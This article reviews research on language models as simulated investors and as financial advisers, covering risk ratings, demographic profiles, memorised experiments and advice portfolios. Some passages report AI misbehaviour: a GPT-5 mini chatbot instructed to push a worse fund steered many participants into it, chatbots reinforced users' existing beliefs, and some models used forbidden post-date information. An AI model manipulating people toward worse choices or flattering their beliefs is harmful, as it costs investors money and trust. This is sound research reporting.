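The economist John Horton proposed in 2023 that researchers could run economic experiments on language models. According to Lim's *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, Horton's idea is that a model given particular preferences can behave much as people do, so researchers can try out a study on models before paying for human participants.

Surveying models can be much cheaper than surveying people. Lim collected almost 150,000 simulated survey answers, far more than most researchers could afford from human participants. A model can also answer a question again with one detail changed and no memory of its first answer, which a person can't do. Models write out their reasoning on request, which Ouyang and Sui treat as a special advantage because nobody can read a human trader's thoughts during a bubble.

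A simulated investor can stand in for a real one only if the model has the same information as the person and responds to changes in that information in the same way. Simulated investors should also differ from one another about as much as real ones do, and their answers should come from the situation in the prompt, not from memory of a published experiment.

### Models know too little and too much

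People in the Forcerank contests had company names and news that GPT-4o lacked, so the modest match between their rankings and GPT-4o's reflects this difference in information as well as any difference in judgement.

Giving models and people the same text doesn't solve the problem, because a model has knowledge that many people lack. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B play real people over 50 from France, Germany and Spain. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. When the researchers gave the model only a person's basic characteristics, such as age, income and education, it gave the right answer, €2,420, nearly every time. The real people often got it wrong or said they didn't know. A simulation without such mistakes can't show how they affect saving.

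Models may also have information about events after the forecast date, which human forecasters did not have. In *Representative Agents in Disguise*, Rillo (2025) asked models to forecast inflation and house prices as members of a US consumer survey would have done on a given past date. The prompts strictly forbade using later information, but some answers still mentioned major events from after that date, and reasoning models did this extensively.

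### The same change can have the opposite effect

People tend to buy a stock when it suddenly attracts attention. In an experiment that Garcia (2026) presented at a workshop, signs that a stock was going viral cut model investors' demand for it by 45%, so a researcher who had tested only models would have predicted the wrong direction for people.

People and models also differed in how they responded to charts, gains and losses, how closely they traded on their own forecasts, and how often they herded. But both extrapolated too much, especially when a series had little persistence.

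A change in a prompt can also alter more than the researcher intended. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) varied a product's price and checked what else changed in the simulation. A higher price also changed the simulated customer's characteristics and past purchases, and the prices of competing products. In a real experiment, random assignment keeps these the same on average. The simulated demand curves were implausible compared with those from an experiment on people.

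The same could happen with shares. If a prompt says that a stock has fallen by 30%, a model may assume that the company has received bad news, and its answer will then reflect both the price fall and the imagined news. Researchers could rule this out by specifying the news, the company's accounts and everything else that might matter, but that prompt may differ greatly from the situation a real investor faces.

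### Profiles by age, income and gender

A model given no personal details doesn't answer like an average person. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2024) asked 1,272 people in the US to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and asked GPT-4 the same questions. They ran GPT-4 150 times with no profile in the prompt and another 1,200 times with a description of one of eight kinds of person, defined by gender and by whether their age and income were above or below the US median.

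| Investment | People's average rating | GPT-4's average with no profile | Correlation across the eight groups, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.78 |
| Bonds | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| Cash | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.77 |

When GPT-4 was given no profile, 83% of its answers most closely matched those of young people with high incomes, who made up only a quarter of the people surveyed. When given profiles, the model reproduced most of the differences between groups. For example, it rated stocks higher when answering as men or high earners, and cash higher when answering as older people. However, it wrongly rated bonds higher when answering as women than as men.

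Fedyk and colleagues summarise the match with a correlation of 0.73 across all 24 averages (three investments for each of eight groups). This is weak evidence that the profiles helped, because most of the variation comes from people in general liking stocks best and cash least. Repeating GPT-4's no-profile ratings for all eight groups would give a higher correlation with the human averages, about 0.86. The correlations within each type of investment, shown in the table, are better evidence, although each rests on only eight groups.

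The researchers also asked why GPT-4 had favoured stocks when given no profile. They added up to 20 invented examples to the prompt, in which people of various ages and incomes gave the reverse of their usual ratings. With 20 examples, more than half of the model's answers matched those of older people with low incomes. Fedyk and colleagues conclude that the model had been imitating young high earners and did not favour stocks in themselves. But the reversal probably gave stocks low ratings in most of the examples, whatever the person's age, so a model that merely copied the examples would have changed its answers in the same way.

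### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Lim's test was stricter, because each simulated person corresponded to a real one. GPT-4o mini received details such as age, income, education and health for each of 15,000 respondents from national surveys in the US, Australia and Germany. It then rated how much financial risk each person would take, on a scale where 4 meant none.

The model's answers correctly showed that women, older people and people with less education were more cautious, but the sizes of these differences were usually wrong. The answers also overstated people's willingness to take risks, averaging 2.98 compared with 3.33 for the real respondents, where a lower score means more willingness. The spread of the answers was close to the human one, with standard deviations of 0.72 and 0.77.

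A model can reproduce the spread of human answers while getting many individuals wrong. GPT-4o mini matched the respondent's real answer 41% of the time, and the larger GPT-4o 49%. The average and spread of the human answers imply that about half of the respondents chose the most cautious option, so giving that answer for everyone would probably have been right about as often as GPT-4o and more often than GPT-4o mini. Some of the variation in the models' answers must have come from the random choice of tokens, which adds spread but no information about the respondents.

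More detail about each person helps. Garzón and colleagues compared profiles containing seven basic characteristics with profiles that also included the person's answers to about 175 other survey questions. Across 15 test questions, they measured how far the simulated answers were from the real distribution:

distance = ½ × sum of the differences between the real and simulated share of each answer

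The share of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match fell from 42% with basic profiles to 28% with full ones. The full profiles were also needed to reproduce an earlier finding about how financial knowledge, attitude to risk and focus on the future combine to affect retirement saving.

But predictions about individuals were often still weak. When the model estimated how likely a person was to be working full-time after 63, its answers had a correlation with the real ones of 0.08 with basic profiles and 0.28 with full ones. An ordinary statistical method trained on other people's answers reached 0.44. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and a larger one might do better. Garzón and colleagues chose it because privacy rules kept the survey data off commercial systems.

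The most encouraging result comes from Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with over 1,000 people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that these agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the agents would match 68%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, concludes that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals. Even where detailed profiles work, researchers have to question real people first, which removes much of the cost saving.

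Simulated people can also be too consistent. Fedyk and colleagues asked GPT-4 and people which investment they preferred in each pair. Someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash should also prefer stocks to cash. GPT-4 followed this rule 98.7% of the time, and people followed it 84.4% of the time. The people who broke it had often said they were indifferent between two of the options, and they tended to explain that they knew little about investing. GPT-4 may therefore be a poor substitute for people in research on confused investors.

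### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand investors

Running the same prompt 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how one model answers that prompt. It doesn't give 1,000 independent opinions, because every run uses the same parameters and differs only in the random choice of tokens. The error in using the average as an estimate for people has two parts:

error = (model's true average − people's true average) + sampling error

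Running the model more times reduces only the sampling error. In the survey by Fedyk and colleagues, GPT-4's average rating for stocks was 0.8 points too high. If its answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.08 after 150 runs and 0.008 after 15,000. The estimate would still be 0.8 points too high, but the narrower margin would make it look more reliable.

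Switching to another model can change the result more than adding runs does. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave an investor questionnaire to versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama 100 times each and found that their attitudes to risk differed. In simulated markets, one version of Llama produced almost perfect prices, while another of the same size produced a huge bubble. A researcher who tested only one of them would have reached a conclusion about "investors" that depended on which version they chose.

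### Has the model read the experiment?

Many classic experiments appear in textbooks, papers and websites, so a model may have learned the results along with the questions. It will look more rational than people if it repeats the theoretically correct answer, and more human than it would in an unfamiliar situation if it repeats what participants typically did.

Recognising an experiment doesn't determine how a model will behave in it, though. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, o3 named the original study but still produced bubbles.

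Unusually uniform answers can also suggest that a model has memorized a published result. Three of the large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave the usual human answers about sure gains and losses in all 100 attempts, while a sample of 100 people would be very unlikely to agree completely. But the models may simply have had a strong preference for those answers.

Changing the numbers in an old experiment only partly prevents a model from recalling it. A better test is to run a new experiment on people, keep the results private, and check whether models predict them.

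### No savings, no fear and no job to lose

A model told that it has $10,000 to invest loses nothing if the investment fails. A human investor who loses half of their savings may sell because they need the remaining money or can't bear to lose more, and a fund manager may follow the crowd because they are more likely to be fired for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else. A model can describe these pressures and may imitate them when asked, but the consequences themselves can't affect its answer.

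This may help explain some differences in stated preferences. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and found that the models were generally risk-neutral when offered lotteries. A risk-neutral investor values a 50% chance of winning $100 at $50, while many people would accept a smaller guaranteed amount instead. The models in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* also described themselves as long-term investors, and only one answer in 300 gave a horizon of less than three years.

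Telling a model that the stakes are higher is different from actually raising them. Hansen and Lee's models hardly herded even when the prompt described stakes of millions, but this is a weak test of whether imaginary stakes work like real ones, because the models hadn't herded at ordinary stakes either. A stronger test would use a task in which higher real payments are known to change what people do.

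### A stated reason may not be the cause

Models often give reasons that sound human. Fedyk and colleagues compared the ratings with how strongly the explanations emphasised returns and risk. When emphasis on returns was one standard deviation higher, ratings were 0.79 standard deviations higher for people and 0.78 higher for GPT-4. When emphasis on risk was one standard deviation higher, ratings were 0.56 standard deviations lower for both.

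These figures show that GPT-4's explanations fit its ratings as people's do, but thoughts about risk may not have produced those ratings. A model trained on human writing could learn which explanations usually go with which opinions. In Zheng's experiment, irrelevant pictures changed how often models chose a risky stock but had almost no effect on the probabilities they gave, so those probabilities didn't reveal why the choices changed.

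People, like models, misjudge the reasons for their own choices. In both cases, researchers can test a supposed cause by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Ouyang and Sui did this by changing agents' instructions about price trends, but their result doesn't show that the same instructions would have the same effect on people.

### How risky is the advice?

A model doesn't have to resemble a person for researchers to study how it affects investors. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They varied the customer's age (15, 30 or 50) and willingness to take risks, asked each version of the question ten times, and compared the resulting 270 portfolios with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets.

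The models put over 93% of their stock investments in US companies, compared with 59% in the global fund. More than half of the money went into individual stocks or actively managed funds, which try to beat the market and usually charge more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later showed the same kinds of bias.

Winder and colleagues also report "trend chasing", with up to 28% of the money in the three stocks that investors had traded most over the previous three months, compared with 9% in the global fund. This measures a preference for popular stocks more than a momentum view, because investors can trade a stock heavily while its price falls.

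A request to avoid management fees had little effect on most of these risks. A broader instruction to avoid "lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" worked better. It cut the US share to about 80% and reduced the investment in heavily traded stocks until it was no longer clearly different from the fund's. But when the customer asked for socially responsible investments, the models recommended more active management and higher fees.

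The paper's title says that models increase private investors' portfolio risks, but the study had no human participants. It shows that the recommended portfolios were riskier in several ways than a global index fund. Many people don't own such a fund, so whether the advice makes them worse off depends on what they would otherwise have done.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) makes that comparison and reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers asked a broad sample of US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, sent them to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen if people followed the replies throughout their lives. Most people would move closer to what economic theory recommends, with more savings, wider use of diversified stock funds, and less money in stocks as they got older. The two studies used different models and questions, but their conclusions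 are compatible because advice can be worse than an index fund and still better than what people do now.

### Do people follow it?

In the same survey, 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months. Measuring how much the AI changed their decisions requires an experiment.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran one with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom had to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. The value left after fees was:

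(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth

With payments of 50, the first fund leaves the investor with 43.7 times the growth and the second with 42.7, so the first is better however the index performs. With payments of 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second is better. Each participant therefore had one right answer, whatever their attitude to risk.

Some participants could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds. Others talked to a human participant who earned a bonus for selling a particular fund. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund.

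| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training requirements | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. Telling people that a bank provided the chatbot and could profit from their choice made no clear difference. In a smaller group, the influence of professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's but didn't match it.

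So a chatbot can lead people to make a clear mistake. An ordinary investment bias may have a smaller effect, because GPT-5 mini had instructions to persuade and the participants had only a few pounds at stake.

A chatbot can also strengthen what a person already believes. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 374 people to use a search engine, a chatbot or no extra source of information. LeCompte (2026) explains in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* that participants first chose among an ordinary stock fund, a similar fund with environmental and social goals, and cash, knowing only the names. They then researched their options and could change their minds. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, but participants weren't told this.

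People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it than those in either of the other groups. They also found investing less difficult and felt more confident. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between two of them would have to be roughly 10 to 12 percentage points to be statistically significant in a simple comparison, so the effect Damm and colleagues detected was probably not tiny.

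The researchers had also given participants particular beliefs before the search, and participants with the chatbot used it to confirm and strengthen those beliefs. This could happen even when the chatbot had no bias, because people asked questions that invited agreement. Tests with balanced prompts may therefore miss part of the bias in the advice people receive. An investor who asks why a falling stock is about to recover may get a contrarian argument from a model that would otherwise predict a further fall.

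Talking to other people may work better in some cases. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's rising share price and forecast its future price. Those who consulted ChatGPT were more optimistic and less accurate than those who discussed the forecast with colleagues. Because the experiment used only one stock, the difference in accuracy could easily have reversed if Nvidia had risen more, but the difference in optimism doesn't depend on the later price.
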